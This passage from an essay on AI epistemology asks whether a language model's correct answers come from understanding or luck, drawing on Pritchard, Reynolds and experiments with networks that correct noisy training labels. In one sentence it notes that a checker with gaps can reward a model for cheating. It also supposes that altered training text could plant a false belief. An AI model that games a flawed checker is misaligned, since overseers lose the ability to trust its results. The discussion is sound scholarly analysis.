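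Such practice also gives a model some of the contact with the facts that Hila says it lacks. In Reynolds's terms, the model no longer depends only on corrections that writers made before it read their text. But this contact is limited to what a program can check, and no program can grade an explanation of why the Comanche dominated the plains. A checker with gaps can also reward cheating, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat.

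### Is a model's success a matter of luck?

Suppose a model gives the right explanation of the Comanche's success. Models, like the four readers who reached the same account by different routes, can be right for different reasons, some involving more luck than others. A useful test is whether the model would still have been right if its corpus had been slightly different.

The model may be right because most writers were. When 40 pages gave the correct year for the bridge and no wrong year appeared on more than five, a few different pages would not have changed the model's answer. Its success was fairly safe, even though it only reproduced the most common answer. It would have been luck if 20 pages had been right and 18 had shared one mistake, or if someone could easily have posted 45 fabricated pages. On Pritchard's view, understanding can survive such luck if the writers of the correct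 pages had found out the year, because the luck is then only in the model's surroundings, but not if they had guessed.

A model may instead be right because its makers chose the text well. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that models can learn truths about the world only through the people who supply their training text and rate their answers, and that these people can easily distort the truth. If they altered the training text to say that apples are rainbow-coloured, the model would probably believe it. A model can also learn from a proof checker, but the point is fair for most subjects. Good makers protect a model as the careful librarian protected an unskilled reader. Their filtering can ensure that what the model learned in training is not right merely by luck, but the model will still be easily fooled by unfiltered pages it finds when it searches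 the web.

The best case is a model that can tell true from false for itself. Doshi and colleagues' networks did this when they corrected a third of their training answers. They would still have learned the rule if the errors had fallen on different sums. They resemble Mira, who recognises the right explanation of a fire even when an impostor offers a different one. Their ability came partly from their makers' use of weight decay, without which the same kind of network memorised the errors. But a pupil who owes her good judgment to a teacher still uses her own judgment to avoid the next mistake.

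A model's answer alone does not show which of these explains its success. Researchers can change some of the text and retrain a small model, but this is usually too expensive for a large one. Reynolds proposes a cheaper kind of test. If a model is wrong because it lacks a record, giving it a search engine should help. If it is wrong because its answers are inconsistent, comparing several of its answers to the same question should help. Neither test would expose a mistake that nearly every page shares, because the model would repeat it every time and the search engine would find more pages that agree.
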